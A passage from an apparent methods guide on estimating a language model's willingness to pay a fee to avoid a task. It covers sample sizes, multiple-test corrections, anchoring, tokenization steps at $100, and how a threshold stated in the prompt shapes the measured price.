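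*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* used the Bonferroni correction within each group of main hypotheses and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method across the layers of a model. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. It suits a first scan of many amounts if the experimenter plans to retest those that test positive.

These sample sizes are for testing whether the two probabilities differ, but a steep smooth curve can also fall by 20 percentage points over one dollar. Testing whether the fall is larger than the neighbouring falls, using the formula for E with probabilities, takes 2.5 times as many answers at each fee. If the probabilities are 60% at $98 and $99 and 40% at $100 and $101, that means 236 answers at each of these four fees, without a correction for multiple tests.

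Even 236 answers to one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt. To show that the model reacts to $100 in general, the experimenter has to repeat the test with many tasks and wordings, and group answers to related prompts when calculating the uncertainty. Lovering and colleagues, for example, grouped marble problems that had the same pair of colours. If the experimenter can read the log-odds directly, the sample size is the number of prompts.

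### Reading the switch point as a price

If the flip at $100 is a search artefact, it doesn't measure the model's price, and the experimenter has to measure the whole curve again. If an anchor moved the switch point, the price depends on the prompt. For example, a model might switch at $88 after a low number and at $112 after a high one. It is then better to report both figures, or to remove the anchor from the prompt and measure again.

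Compression is less damaging. The model still pays more than half the time below $100 and less than half the time above it, so $100 remains a reasonable estimate of its price. But if the curve is as wide as in the earlier illustration, where the model still paid $173 in 10% of runs, the model is almost as likely to pay $100 as $99.

When roundness or tokenization causes a lasting step, the price is uncertain in both directions. In the second set of invented results, the log-odds are 1.00 at $99 and fall by 0.03 per dollar. Continuing this line without the step gives a switch point of $132. Extending the line above the step backwards from −0.50 at $100 gives $83. The experimenter can't tell from the step whether the numeral makes the model too willing to pay below $100 or too reluctant above it, so the price could be anywhere between $83 and $132. A dip at exactly $100 is easier to handle,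 because the experimenter can leave out that fee and fit the curve to the others.

What a threshold means depends on where the model got it. A budget the user states is the user's limit, and the midpoint of a range is unrelated to the task. If the model refuses by convention to pay $100 or more to avoid a task, avoiding it may still be worth more than $100 to the model, just as the shoppers who stop buying at a whole-dollar price may value the item above that price.

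Correct arithmetic can also produce a sharp flip. When Tak and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before choosing between a gamble and a sure payment, its choices switched sharply near the point where the two had equal expected value. Suppose the prompt in the $100 case says that sorting the addresses takes four hours and that the user's time is worth $25 an hour. The most the model should pay is then $100, or $104 if the time is worth $26 an hour. The $100 is a real price in this case, but it comes from the hourly rate in the prompt and doesn't show how much the model would pay to avoid the task without being told what an hour was worth.
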